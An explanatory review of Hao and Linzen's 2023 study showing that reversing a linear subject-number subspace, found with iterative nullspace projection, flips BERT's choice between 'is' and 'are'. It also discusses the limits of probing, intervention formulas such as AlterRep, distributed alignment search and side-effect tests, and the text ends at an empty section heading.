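# Hao and Linzen (2023) on linear encodings of subject number in transformers

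## What question did Hao and Linzen set out to answer?

Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, found that the language model BERT chooses between "is" and "are" using a simple geometric code for whether the subject is singular or plural. BERT normally chose the correct verb in 91.7% of their test sentences, but when they reversed this code inside the model, it chose the wrong verb in 84.6%.

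Hao and Linzen used elementary grammar to study a more general problem, how to tell whether a neural network uses a piece of information that researchers can find inside it. Both worked at New York University at the time. Hao's research combines mathematical linguistics and the theory of computation with the analysis of neural networks, according to Boston University's page *Sophie Hao*. Linzen had been testing language models on syntax, the structure of sentences, since 2016.

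### BERT and its hidden vectors

A language model assigns probabilities to words in context. BERT, which Google released in October 2018, gives every entry in its vocabulary a probability of filling a gap in a sentence, based on the words on both sides. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained the model on about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. They selected 15% of the word pieces at random, replaced most of these with a mask symbol, and trained the model to predict the originals. (A second training task, judging whether one passage followed another, matters little here.) The text had no labels marking subjects or verbs, so BERT learned whatever it encodes about grammatical number from ordinary text.

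BERT is a transformer, a network in which every word position draws information from the other positions, layer after layer. BERT-base, the size that Hao and Linzen studied, has 12 such layers. An embedding layer first turns each position into a list of 768 numbers, called a hidden vector. Each later layer computes a new vector for every position from the vectors in the layer below, and the model calculates its probabilities from the final vector at the masked position. Leaving aside punctuation and the markers that BERT adds at either end, an eight-word sentence has 104 hidden vectors. Eight are in the embedding layer, which Hao and Linzen count as layer 0, and eight are in each of the 12 layers above it. At layer 0 the vector for "author" depends only on that word and its place in the sentence, but a few layers up it may contain information from anywhere in the sentence.

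A list of 768 numbers is also a point in a 768-dimensional space, so we can talk about directions in that space. To measure how far a vector extends along a direction, we multiply each of its numbers by a fixed weight and add the results. For example, if vectors had three numbers instead of 768 and the weights were 0.6, 0.8 and 0, a singular subject with the vector (2, 1, 5) would have the sum 1.2 + 0.8 + 0 = 2. A plural subject with the vector (−1, −2, 5) would have the sum −0.6 − 1.6 + 0 = −2.2. A positive sum would indicate a singular subject and a negative sum a plural one. The third number has a weight of 0, so it can record something else without affecting the sum.

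A linear subspace is the set of all points reachable by combining a few directions. For example, two directions span a plane. An encoding of subject number is linear if weighted sums of a vector's entries are enough to separate singular from plural. A model could instead use a nonlinear encoding, such as giving a vector's first two entries the same sign for singular and opposite signs for plural. The vectors would still contain the information, but no single weighted sum would sort them into the right groups.

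### Subject-verb agreement as a test

An English verb in the present tense takes its form from its subject: "the author is happy", "the authors are happy". Hao and Linzen illustrate their test with this sentence:

> The author that the teachers admire ____ happy.

The correct verb is "is", because the subject, "author", is singular. But the nearest noun, "teachers", is plural, and so is the verb right before the gap, "admire". A model that matched the verb to the closest noun would choose "are". Linguists call such an intervening noun an attractor, and attractors sometimes cause people to make mistakes too. To avoid the mistake reliably, a speaker or a model has to track which noun heads the subject, however many words separate it from the verb.

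Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, made this into a test for neural networks. Because any present-tense verb in a corpus provides both a question and its answer, they could draw about 1.35 million items from Wikipedia. They tested LSTMs, networks that read a sentence one word at a time and carry a memory forward. An LSTM trained to predict the number of the coming verb made errors on only 0.83% of the items. The error rate was this low partly because most natural sentences are easy. Even versions that saw only the nouns had error rates below 5%. The full network's error rate rose to 17.6% when there were four attractors between subject and verb.

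Linzen and colleagues also trained an LSTM only to predict the next word, and checked whether it gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one. On the hardest sentences it did worse than chance. They concluded that training on word prediction alone was not enough for a model to learn this kind of grammar.

Later work softened that conclusion. The review *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020) describes next-word LSTMs that reached high agreement accuracy in English, Hebrew, Italian and Russian, though such networks still did poorly on sentences like "The farmer that the parents love swims". Results from BERT weakened the conclusion further. In *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, Goldberg (2019) masked the verb and compared BERT's scores for its singular and plural forms. On Wikipedia sentences, BERT-base was right 96% or 97% of the time, whether there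 was one attractor or four. On artificial sentences built like the one about the author and the teachers, it scored 89%, against 50% for an earlier LSTM and 85% for human participants. Goldberg cautioned that the comparison is loose, since BERT had learned from more text and could see the words after the verb. He had expected a transformer to fail, and wrote that the results surprised him. Hao and Linzen used his procedure but tested only "is" and "are".

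High scores like these are evidence that BERT tracks subjects, but not of how it does so. They are also uneven. In *Does BERT really agree?*, Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022) tested BERT on grammatical but meaningless sentences, so that it could not rely on which words usually go together. BERT handled simple sentence patterns but failed when there was even one attractor. In *Subject-verb agreement with Seq2Seq transformers*, Wilson, Zhou and Frank tested a different family of transformers and found that larger models made fewer errors, but that the models' errors depended more on closeness in the word sequence than human errors do. A correct "is" may therefore come from a representation of the subject's number, or from a looser mixture of cues that happens to work on the test sentences. Finding out which requires looking inside the model.

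### Why a successful probe is not enough

Researchers usually look inside a model by probing. They run many sentences through BERT, save the hidden vectors at the subject's position, label each one singular or plural, and train a small classifier to predict the label from the vector. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates, so its success on new sentences is evidence of a linear encoding. Simple probes are also useful because more complex ones can score well by memorising their training examples, in which case the score doesn't measure what the model encodes. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the evidence for this.

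Researchers train a linear probe after they train the model, and the probe's training does not involve the model's own task. The probe's accuracy therefore shows that the vectors and the property are correlated, but not that the model's predictions depend on that correlation. Belinkov regards this as a main limitation of the method.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested probing on a small task where they knew which information the network needed. They trained a network to judge whether two strings made of the letters *a* and *b* began with the same letter, so that "a" and "ab" match while "a" and "ba" do not. They then inserted the letter *c* at random into half of the strings, always after the first letter, so that it had no bearing on the answer. A probe could still detect from the network's vectors whether a string contained a *c*, with accuracy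 well above chance. Networks with smaller vectors retained less of this information, which suggests that a network with spare capacity may keep information it doesn't need.

Ravichander and colleagues obtained a similar result for subject number itself. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using 102,452 pairs in which every subject was singular, so number could not help with the task. Probes still recovered subject number in new sentences with 78.9% accuracy from one of these networks, compared with 81.5% from a network trained on both singular and plural subjects, and 50% for guessing. Much of this information came from the ready-made word vectors that the networks started with. When the networks started without them, accuracy fell to about 69% for both, still clearly above chance.

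Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, found the same gap in BERT, a larger network than these, for a property other than number. The objection might seem weaker for number itself, which BERT does need to predict verbs. A linear probe on BERT's final layer could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, where always giving the more common answer would score 59.3%. They then deleted the directions that carried this information and had BERT predict words again. Its accuracy went from 94.0% to 94.2% when the words were visible, and from 57.7% to 56.9% when they were masked, as in BERT's training. Deleting fine-grained part-of-speech information lowered accuracy on visible words from 94.1% to 12.3%, while deleting an equal number of random directions left it at 56.5%. Linear probes had decoded both properties about equally well, but only part of speech made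 much difference to BERT's predictions. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them by the last.

Their procedure is an intervention, which means they deliberately change the model's hidden vectors at one layer and let the remaining layers run as usual. They then compare the output with what the model produces without the change. The three kinds of evidence for subject-verb agreement are as follows.

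| Evidence | What the researcher does | What a positive result establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Masks the verb and compares the probabilities of "is" and "are" | BERT favours the correct verb in the sentences tested |
| Probing | Trains a classifier to predict subject number from hidden vectors | The vectors contain information about number |
| Intervention | Changes the part of the vectors that seems to carry number | The choice of verb depends on that part |

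### From "influences" to "determines"

Hao and Linzen hypothesize that at least one layer of BERT encodes the subject's number linearly, along a handful of directions in its 768-dimensional space. They call the space that these directions span the number subspace. If BERT uses this subspace to represent number, then moving a vector to the opposite side of it, while leaving the rest of the vector unchanged, should make BERT treat "author" as "authors" and choose "are".

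Hao and Linzen required BERT's accuracy to fall towards zero, with the model consistently wrong, before concluding that they had written the opposite number into its vectors. Damage to the vectors can also lower accuracy, but a model that has lost all information about number should guess, and so be right about half the time. They therefore counted a fall to around 50% only as erasure.

Hao and Linzen wanted to answer the common complaint that neural networks are "black boxes" whose outputs people can observe but whose inner workings they can't understand. BERT was a natural model to study because Rogers (2020), in *A Primer in BERTology*, had surveyed more than 150 studies of it and concluded that it clearly works well, but that why it does is less clear. Hao and Linzen respond with a single case, showing that BERT encodes one grammatical feature, subject number, in a format simple enough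 that a person can edit it and predict what the model will do next.

How much the case proves depends on whether a linear encoding *influences* the model's behaviour or *determines* it. In Hao and Linzen's usage, an encoding influences behaviour if changing it shifts the model's choices somewhat, but other representations, perhaps non-linear ones, have more effect on them. This is how they interpret earlier interventions, which had mostly produced small effects. An encoding determines behaviour if the model chooses the verb form that matches it. Suppose a researcher reverses the encoding in 100 sentences where BERT would otherwise choose the right verb form. If 20 of the verbs change, the encoding has influence, but something else keeps the other 80 correct. If all 100 change, the encoding determines the verb form, because nothing else in the model is strong enough to override it.

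Hao and Linzen claim the stronger relation both in their title and in the text, which describes linear encodings that "fully determine" how the model conjugates verbs. They also conclude that the mechanism behind verb conjugation is itself linear. The size of the effect alone does not establish this, since BERT's later layers could process a linear encoding non-linearly.

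## How does the method find and reverse subject number?

Hao and Linzen first estimated which directions in BERT's hidden vectors encode subject number. They then moved vectors along those directions while BERT processed a sentence, and checked which verb it gave a higher probability.

### Finding the number subspace

Hao and Linzen found the directions using iterative nullspace projection (INLP). Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) developed this method in *Null It Out* to remove information from vectors, for example to prevent a program that screens job applicants from using their gender. *Amnesic Probing* also used INLP for its deletions. Hao and Linzen wanted the list of directions that INLP produces as it removes the information. The procedure for one layer of BERT is as follows.

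1. Run sentences through BERT and save the hidden vector at the position of each main subject. Hao and Linzen used 4,000 vectors, balanced between singular and plural.
2. Train a linear probe to tell the singular vectors from the plural ones.
3. Scale the probe's list of weights to length 1 and keep it as the first direction, b₁.
4. Erase b₁ from the data, by subtracting from each vector the part that lies along it.
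5. Train a new probe on what remains, keep its direction as b₂, and repeat until there are k directions.

A probe's nullspace is the set of vectors for which its weighted sum is zero, and step 4 moves every vector to the nearest point in that set. The probe from step 2 is then useless, but a new probe can often still do better than chance, because several directions may each carry part of the information. When Ravfogel and colleagues applied INLP to word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at separating stereotypically male words from female ones fell from 100% to 49.3% after 35 rounds. A small non-linear network still reached 85.0%, so INLP removes only the information that a linear classifier can use.

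Each new direction is at a right angle to the earlier ones. After step 4, every vector has a coordinate of 0 along b₁, so weight on b₁ cannot help the next probe. Training that starts from zero weights, or penalises large ones, leaves that weight at 0.

Hao and Linzen tried 2, 4 and 8 directions. Even 8 is only about 1% of BERT's 768 dimensions. They took their sentences from Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021). *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* had also used INLP, and it describes a trade-off in choosing k, the number of rounds. More rounds capture more of the relevant information, but the later directions are less closely related to it, and 768 rounds would return the whole space. Hao and Linzen ran everything five times, with a fresh sample of 4,000 vectors each time, to check that the results didn't depend on the sample.

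### Moving a vector to the other side

A hidden vector h has a coordinate along each of the k directions. The coordinate λⱼ is the weighted sum of h's entries, with the entries of bⱼ as the weights. The intervention replaces h with

> h̃ = h − α Σ λⱼbⱼ

where the sum runs over the k number directions and α is the intensity.

Subtracting αλ₁b₁ changes the vector's coordinate along b₁ from λ₁ to (1 − α)λ₁, since b₁ has length 1. Subtracting multiples of b₂, b₃ and so on does not affect this coordinate, because the directions are at right angles. Each of the k coordinates is likewise multiplied by 1 − α, and the vector's other 768 − k coordinates stay the same.

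Suppose vectors had only two coordinates, one for number and one for everything else, and a singular subject had the vector (0.6, 1.3).

| Intensity α | Number coordinate λ becomes | (0.6, 1.3) becomes | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | (0, 1.3) | Erases |
| 2 | −λ | (−0.6, 1.3) | Mirrors |
| 3 | −2λ | (−1.2, 1.3) | Overshoots twofold |
| 5 | −4λ | (−2.4, 1.3) | Overshoots fourfold |

Hao and Linzen describe their intervention as a reflection, which is exactly true only at α = 2. They tried intensities of 2, 3 and 5, and their main results use α = 5 with eight directions, the combination with the largest effect (84.6% wrong verbs). At α = 5, each number coordinate moves to the other side of zero, four times as far away as it started. A reflection would keep the vector's length the same, but in the example α = 5 increases it from about 1.4 to 2.7.

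Large overshoots can damage a model's output. In *MidSteer*, Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) study the same formula for a single direction, using it to control what a model writes. In one experiment, they applied it at every attention layer of Llama-2-7B-chat to make toxic text more helpful. Another model rated, from 0 to 10, how well the output still expressed four unrelated concepts, such as politeness and mathematics. The average rating was 8.46 without the intervention, 8.45 at an intensity of 3, and 3.11 at 5. Hao and Linzen changed one layer at a time in a different model, so overshooting may have damaged their vectors less. They also tested for side effects.

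Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that whether an overshoot is misleading depends on how later layers use it. If those layers respond only to the sign of the number coordinate, −2.4 has the same effect as −0.6 and the overshoot is harmless. If they also respond to its size, a value that BERT never normally produces could trigger computations that BERT doesn't use for ordinary sentences, and the output could still appear to confirm the hypothesis. A reversal at α = 2 would therefore be easier to interpret than one at α = 5.

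### How AlterRep differs

Hao and Linzen adapted their intervention from AlterRep, which Ravfogel and colleagues had used to change whether BERT treats a verb as part of a relative clause. In AlterRep, the researcher first chooses which side the vector should end up on. For the negative side, the formula is

> h⁻ = hᴺ + α Σ (−1)ˢ λⱼbⱼ

where hᴺ is the part of h outside the subspace, and the exponent s is 1 if λⱼ is zero or positive and 0 if it is negative. A positive coordinate λⱼ becomes −αλⱼ, and a negative one becomes αλⱼ, which is still negative. A matching formula makes every coordinate positive.

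The two α's are on different scales. AlterRep starts from a vector with the relevant part already removed, so it produces an exact mirror image at α = 1, while Hao and Linzen's formula does so at α = 2. Ravfogel and colleagues used α = 4 with eight directions, which turns a coordinate of 0.6 into −2.4, just as α = 5 does in Hao and Linzen's formula. When they raised α to 8, and to a lesser degree at 6, BERT made more mistakes on control sentences that the intervention should not have affected. They suggest that the vectors had moved too far from their normal range. They did not report this problem at 4, which is mildly reassuring about Hao and Linzen's setting, though they were studying a different property.

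Choosing the side matters when a probe misclassifies a vector. Suppose that positive coordinates indicate singular, and that a singular subject's vector has coordinates of 0.6 along one direction and −0.1 along another. At the settings above, AlterRep would change these to −2.4 and −0.4, which both indicate plural. Hao and Linzen's formula multiplies both by −4, which gives −2.4 and 0.4. The second coordinate now indicates singular, which works against the reversal. However, their formula doesn't require knowing the subject's number in advance.

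### Reading the accuracy

Hao and Linzen scored each answer by comparing only the probabilities of "is" and "are", however unlikely BERT considered both words.

Hao and Linzen take accuracy near 0% to mean that the intervention reversed subject number, and accuracy near 50% to mean that it only erased it. This rule holds even if BERT favours one verb. Suppose the intervention damaged the vectors so much that BERT predicted "is" in a fraction p of sentences, whatever the subject. It would be right for a fraction p of the singular subjects and 1 − p of the plural ones. With equal numbers of each in the test set, accuracy is ½p + ½(1 − p) = ½ for any p. To score well below 50%, BERT must still distinguish singular subjects from plural ones and tend to predict the wrong verb.

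If BERT lost the subject's number, it might match the verb to the nearest noun instead of guessing. In "The author that the teachers admire ____ happy", it would then predict "are", which would look like a reversal. In "The author that the teacher admires ____ happy", it would predict "is", which is correct. Ravfogel and colleagues' test data contain both kinds of sentence. If they are about equally common, accuracy would average about 50%, the same as with guessing.

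An accuracy of 50% is harder to interpret than one near zero. It could mean that the intervention erased BERT's encoding of the subject's number in every sentence, or that it reversed the encoding in half of the sentences and left it unchanged in the other half.

### Do singular and plural lie on opposite sides of zero?

Hao and Linzen assume that if the coordinates λ₁, …, λₖ encode a singular subject, then −λ₁, …, −λₖ encode a plural one, and vice versa. This does not follow from the encoding being linear. Suppose that along some direction singular subjects have an average coordinate of 0.2 and plural subjects an average of 1.0, and that BERT's later layers treat anything above the midpoint, 0.6, as plural. A weighted sum can separate the two groups, but both averages are positive, so negating the singular average gives −0.2, which the later layers would still treat as singular.

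| Subject | Before | α = 2 | α = 5 | Reflection about 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | 0.2 (singular) | −0.2 (singular) | −0.8 (singular) | 1.0 (plural) |
| Plural | 1.0 (plural) | −1.0 (singular) | −4.0 (singular) | 0.2 (singular) |

The formula turns plurals into singulars but moves singulars further away from the plurals. Raising the intensity makes this worse. BERT would choose "is" every time, so its accuracy would be 50%, and this would count as erasure under Hao and Linzen's rule. Even α = 1 would not remove the information neutrally, since a coordinate of 0 is well inside the singular range.

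Reflecting each vector about the average of the data solves this problem. Gaintseva and colleagues prove that the plain reflection is the smallest change that reverses a concept's linear signal when the data have an average of zero and the same spread in every direction. Otherwise, the best solution includes a constant term that keeps the average unchanged. In the example, with equal numbers of singular and plural subjects, the average is 0.6, so λ becomes 1.2 − λ and the two groups swap places.

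How much this problem could have affected Hao and Linzen's intervention depends partly on their probe. A linear probe may have a bias term, a constant that it adds to its weighted sum before checking whether the result is positive. A probe with a bias term of −0.6 would separate the two groups above perfectly, but the intervention formula uses only the weights and would ignore the bias. A probe without a bias term has to put its boundary at zero, so its training favours directions that put the groups on opposite sides of zero. The boundary passes through zero in the original description of INLP. Ravfogel and colleagues also assume this in their proof that AlterRep always moves a vector to the intended side of every probe. Hao and Linzen say only that they used a "linear probe", without specifying its type or whether it had a bias term.

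An offset is plausible for number, since some evidence suggests that language models mark plural more strongly than singular. But an offset would cause Hao and Linzen's method to miss a reversal rather than falsely detect one. Accuracy can approach zero only if both singular and plural subjects switch sides, so a result near zero is evidence that they started on roughly opposite sides.

### Does BERT use the direction that the probe finds?

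INLP chooses directions by how well they predict the subject's number from the vectors. BERT's later layers may use a different direction, along which the vectors also differ.

One way around this is to choose the direction by its effect on the model. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced a method that does this, distributed alignment search, in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. For subject number, it would start from a pair of sentences, such as one about "the author" and one about "the authors". It rotates the hidden vectors of both, so that the new axes are combinations of the old ones, and replaces one or more coordinates of the first vector with those of the second. Then it rotates the result back and lets the model continue. If the replaced coordinates carry number, the model should now use "are" with "the author".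 The rotation starts out random, and gradient descent adjusts it until the model's output changes as it should. The new value comes from a real sentence, so the method doesn't need singular and plural to be on opposite sides of zero. In the example above, it would replace 0.2 with 1.0.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, used distributed alignment search as a benchmark for probes. They gave Llama-2-7B 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19" and trained probes to predict the person's year of birth from the model's hidden vector at the end of the name. Then they replaced one person's coordinate along the probe's direction with another's and checked whether the model's predicted decade changed to match. Their "intervention loss" is the remaining error, measured as an average squared distance in decades.

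An ordinary least-squares probe had an intervention loss of 13.7, the same as making no change, which corresponds to a typical miss of about 3.7 decades. A regularised probe, which penalises large weights, had a loss of 7.1 (about 2.7 decades), and distributed alignment search, which learns its direction from interventions, had a loss of 6.4 (about 2.5 decades). The ordinary probe was the best of the three at predicting birth years in its training data, but its direction was nearly perpendicular to the one that distributed alignment search found, at an angle of 84.7°. The angle for the regularised probe was 26.3°.

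Emneby and colleagues explain the failure with a formula for the weight that a probe gives to each of the data's principal directions, the uncorrelated axes along which the vectors vary:

> weight = covariance with the target ÷ (variance + penalty)

Here the penalty is per training example, and an ordinary probe has a penalty of 0. Suppose one direction has a variance of 100 and a covariance of 5 with the target, while another has a variance of 0.01 and, by chance, a covariance of 0.01. The ordinary probe gives them weights of 0.05 and 1, so it points mostly along the second, uninformative direction. With a penalty of 1, the weights become roughly 0.05 and 0.01, so the probe points mostly along the first.

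This result does not transfer directly to Hao and Linzen. The formula covers only regressions on a continuous target, which Emneby and colleagues used as probes, whereas a number probe sorts vectors into two classes. Emneby and colleagues also tested only one large language model, and chose the penalty strength that gave the lowest intervention loss among those they tried. Hao and Linzen had more data per dimension, with 4,000 vectors for 768 dimensions compared with 8,000 for 4,096, which leaves less room for chance correlations. Ravfogel and colleagues used a regularised classifier when they first tested INLP on word vectors, but Hao and Linzen don't say whether they did the same.

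In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) provide a closer comparison, because they used classifier probes and included subject-verb agreement among their 29 grammatical tasks. They swapped coordinates between paired sentences and measured how far the model's preference moved towards the other verb or word, on a logarithmic scale where 0 means no effect. For the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia language model, the average over all tasks was 9.95 for distributed alignment search, 3.42 for linear probes and 0.01 for random directions. The classifier probes therefore found directions that the model used, but distributed alignment search found directions with larger average effects.

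Distributed alignment search has a weakness of its own, which is that it can train a model's output to follow almost any rule. When Arora and colleagues adjusted for how well each method could impose an arbitrary mapping, the order reversed, with 3.79 for probes and 2.48 for distributed alignment search. This is an advantage of Hao and Linzen's approach. Their probes learned only to label subjects as singular or plural, and never received any feedback about BERT's choice of verb. If moving vectors along such a direction reverses the verb, the training procedure cannot have built that effect in. (Hao and Linzen did choose α and k by the size of the effect, but from only nine combinations.)

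The intervention can fail for many reasons. Singular and plural may be on the same side of zero, or the probe may have found a direction that BERT doesn't use. Ravfogel and colleagues add that BERT's later layers are non-linear and may transform the altered vector in ways that a linear method can't account for. Hao and Linzen accept that their approach can never prove that BERT doesn't use a linear encoding, because INLP may have failed to detect it.

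## What happened when the encoding was reversed?

Hao and Linzen's intervention made BERT choose the wrong verb in most sentences. At layer 8, where they report their main result, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 15.4%, far below the 50% they would have counted as erasure.

### The main result

In every test sentence, a relative clause separates the subject from the main verb, as in "The author that the teacher admires is happy". Hao and Linzen masked the main verb and intervened on one layer at a time, from layer 0 to 12. They changed the hidden vectors at every word position in the global intervention and only at the subject's position in the local one.

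Hao and Linzen's main results use α = 5 and k = 8, which had the largest effect of the nine settings they tried. Picking the best of several settings tends to exaggerate an effect. However, the effect grew with both α and k, and the other settings gave the same overall pattern, so the choice probably affects the size of the effect more than its direction.

The global intervention at layer 8 made 84.6% of BERT's choices wrong. A perfect reversal would have made 91.7% wrong, because BERT was already wrong in 8.3% of the sentences and switching those choices would correct them. The reported figures imply that BERT switched away from the correct verb in between 83% and 92% of the sentences it had originally got right, depending on how many of its original mistakes also switched. This is close to the "determines" end of the scale, but something kept the verb correct in at least 8% of those sentences.

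The local intervention at layer 8 had a much weaker effect, lowering accuracy only to 57.5%. A figure this close to 50% could mean either that the intervention erased the encoding of number or that it reversed the encoding in some sentences and failed to in others. To find out more, Hao and Linzen divided the sentences into two groups.

### Where in BERT is the subject's number?

In some of the sentences, the subject is not the only word that reveals its number:

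> The author that admires the teachers ____ happy.

Here "admires" agrees with "author", so a reader who missed the subject could still work out that it is singular. Hao and Linzen call such a verb a redundant cue. "The author that the teachers admire ____ happy" has no redundant cue, because "admire" agrees with "teachers".

In sentences without redundant cues, changing only the subject's vector at any layer from 0 to 6 brought accuracy close to zero, as did changing every vector. BERT's choice there therefore depended on number information at the subject's position. In sentences with redundant cues, changing the subject's vector had no effect, either alone or together with the embedded verb's vector.

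The 57.5% is therefore probably an average over two very different groups of sentences. For example, accuracy of 5% on two fifths of the sentences and 92% on the rest would average about 57%, even though BERT's accuracy would not be near chance in either group.

In layers 10 to 12, even the global intervention had no effect. Hao and Linzen suspected that their directions, which came from the vectors of subjects, did not capture number in these layers, so they looked for new directions using vectors from the main verb's position. When they reversed the encoding along these new directions at layer 12, accuracy fell to 7.6%, about what we would expect from a complete reversal.

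Hao and Linzen conclude that in the upper layers BERT uses only the main verb's position. At layer 12 this must be true, because BERT calculates its probabilities for the masked word from the final vector at that position, so changing the subject's final vector could not affect the verb, whatever that vector encodes. The failure of the global intervention is more informative, because that intervention did change the vector at the masked position, but along directions that did not matter there.

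A linear encoding is also less surprising at layer 12 than at layer 8. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) point out in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* that a network has to make the information that distinguishes its outputs linearly separable by its final layer. BERT still has four layers of non-linear processing after layer 8, so the reversal there is stronger evidence about how the model works internally.

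### Erasing number instead of reversing it

A year earlier, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) had found that BERT uses a linear encoding of number. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, they studied the same version of BERT with INLP, but they erased number instead of reversing it, and they used natural sentences from Wikipedia that Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg had collected for their 2016 test. They erased number either at the subject, using directions from nouns, or at the masked verb, using directions from masked verbs, and measured how many percentage points of accuracy BERT lost.

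| Layer | Loss from erasing at the subject | Loss from erasing at the masked verb |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 4 |
| 4 | 28 | 1 |
| 6 | 22 | 1 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 29 |
| 11 | 0 | 33 |
| 12 | 0 | 23 |

These losses are smaller than Hao and Linzen's partly because a model without number information can still guess correctly. Lasri and colleagues also removed directions until their probe could no longer recover number, which took between 17 and 70 directions for nouns, while the reversal experiment used at most eight. Removing the same number of random directions lowered accuracy by at most 6 points at layer 0 and by 1 point or less at higher layers, so the losses did not come simply from deleting so much of each vector.

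In both experiments, BERT relied on the subject's position in the lower layers and the verb's position in the upper ones, but the change came at different layers. Hao and Linzen conclude that, without redundant cues, number stays tied to the subject until layer 9, whereas erasing it at the subject has little effect from layer 7 onwards. The experiments used different sentences, which may fully explain the discrepancy. Another possibility is that other positions already hold a copy of the number by layer 7. If so, those copies would still determine the verb's form after the subject's copy was erased, but an exaggerated reversal at the subject could outweigh them.

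To study how number gets from the subject to the verb, Lasri and colleagues blocked attention, the mechanism that passes information between word positions, in ranges of layers. When they blocked it only from the subject to the masked verb, accuracy fell by only about 10%, and blocking layers 6 to 10 caused nearly all of this drop. When they blocked it from the subject to every position, accuracy fell by up to 40%, with the largest effect from blocking layers 2 to 8. Most of the information therefore seems to travel through other words. This would also explain why erasing number at either the subject or the verb reduced accuracy so little at layers 7 and 8.

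They also found that BERT encodes number differently for nouns and verbs. Erasing the noun directions at the masked verb, or the verb directions at the subject, did almost no damage. This matches what Hao and Linzen found in layers 10 to 12, where directions from the verb's position worked but directions from subjects did not.

### Why did changing the subject and the embedded verb have no effect?

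Hao and Linzen attribute this result to a redundant cue, which they say causes BERT to spread the encoding of number over several positions. Changing two of them would then leave the correct number encoded in the others. This is plausible at layer 8, where changing every position had about twice the effect of changing the subject alone. The attention results also show number passing through intermediate words.

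However, spreading cannot explain a failure at layer 0, because no information has moved between positions yet. In "The author that admires the teachers ____ happy", only "author" and "admires" carry the subject's number at this layer. Reversing the encoding in both words should have the same effect as giving BERT "The authors that admire the teachers ____ happy", so BERT should predict "are".

Hao and Linzen plot this test for layers 0 to 12 and say it had no effect, without making an exception for any layer. If that includes layer 0, as their wording suggests, the intervention must have failed to reverse the number of "admires".

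Separate encodings for nouns and verbs could explain the failure. The directions came from subjects, which are nouns, and may not have captured the number of a verb. BERT would then have received a plural "authors" with a singular "admires", and matched its prediction to the verb's number.

Lasri and colleagues' probing results complicate the separate-encodings explanation. The directions their probes found for nouns and for ordinary, unmasked verbs were roughly opposite in the first six layers, and close to perpendicular only after that. In the lower layers, probes trained on nouns also systematically predicted the wrong number for verbs, and vice versa, perhaps because a word like "hit" can be a singular noun or a plural verb. So the noun directions there do carry information about a verb's number, with the signs swapped. Hao and Linzen's intervention could have reversed that information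 too, because it changes the sign of a coordinate regardless of which sign stands for singular. The separate-encodings explanation therefore requires that BERT gets much of a verb's number from other directions, or that singular and plural verbs lie on the same side of zero along the noun directions. Lasri and colleagues erased the noun directions at the verb's position only when the verb was masked, so their experiments don't show which directions BERT uses for an ordinary verb.

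A direct test would find a second set of directions from embedded verbs, then reverse them at "admires" while reversing the noun directions at "author". If BERT then chose "are" at layer 0, that would show the original intervention had missed the verb's encoding. Until someone runs this test, separate encodings are only a possible explanation for the results at the lowest layers. By layer 8, spreading is a plausible explanation.

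When the embedded verb also showed the subject's number, reversing the encoding at the subject's position did not change BERT's choice, so in these sentences that encoding alone did not determine the choice.

### Other versions of BERT and side effects

Hao and Linzen repeated the experiment on the MultiBERTs, 25 BERT-base models trained from different random starting weights. The results were similar, so the original finding was not specific to one training run. These models all have the same design, but subject number also seems easy to switch in other language models. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) obtained singular verbs from such models by removing features for "plural" from plural subjects.

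Hao and Linzen also checked whether the number subspace contains information about anything else. They applied the intervention to number-neutral words, by which they mean all words except nouns and verbs, and used perplexity to measure how well BERT could still predict them. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric average of the probabilities that a model gives to the correct words, so a higher perplexity means worse predictions. For example, if a model gives two correct words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the geometric average is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4.

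Intervening along the number subspace did not raise perplexity, whereas intervening along eight random directions multiplied it by 52.8 on average. Hao and Linzen conclude that the subspace encodes number selectively.

This comparison would be more convincing if both interventions moved the vectors equally far, but Hao and Linzen do not report the distances. Each intervention moves a vector by α times the length of its component in the chosen subspace. For eight random directions out of 768, that component has on average 8/768 of the vector's squared length, so it is about a tenth as long as the vector. At α = 5, the random intervention therefore moves a typical vector by about half its length. The number intervention may have moved the vectors for words like "the" much less, if they have small coordinates along the number directions.

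We would expect small coordinates if the directions encode only number, but also if BERT's vectors vary little along those directions for some other reason. A fairer control would adjust the random intervention to move each vector as far as the number intervention does.

The test also leaves out nouns and verbs, the words whose number the intervention is meant to change. Reversing the number of "author" might alter other information in its vector without affecting predictions of "the" or "happy".

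Canby and colleagues tested for a closely related side effect, whether using AlterRep to reverse the subject's number at the masked verb disturbs BERT's encoding of another noun's number, such as that of "keys" in "the boy with the keys". They measured the results in the final layer with two separately trained probes. At the setting with the best balance between the two goals, AlterRep scored 1.00 out of 1 for how completely it changed the subject's number and 0.72 for how well it preserved the other noun's. Even a complete reversal of one word's number can therefore disturb what the vector encodes about another's. That setting was α = 0.1, which moves each coordinate to the intended side of zero at a tenth of its original size, so the reversed coordinates do not need to be large, at least in the final layer and judging by the probe.

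### Were earlier effects really weaker?

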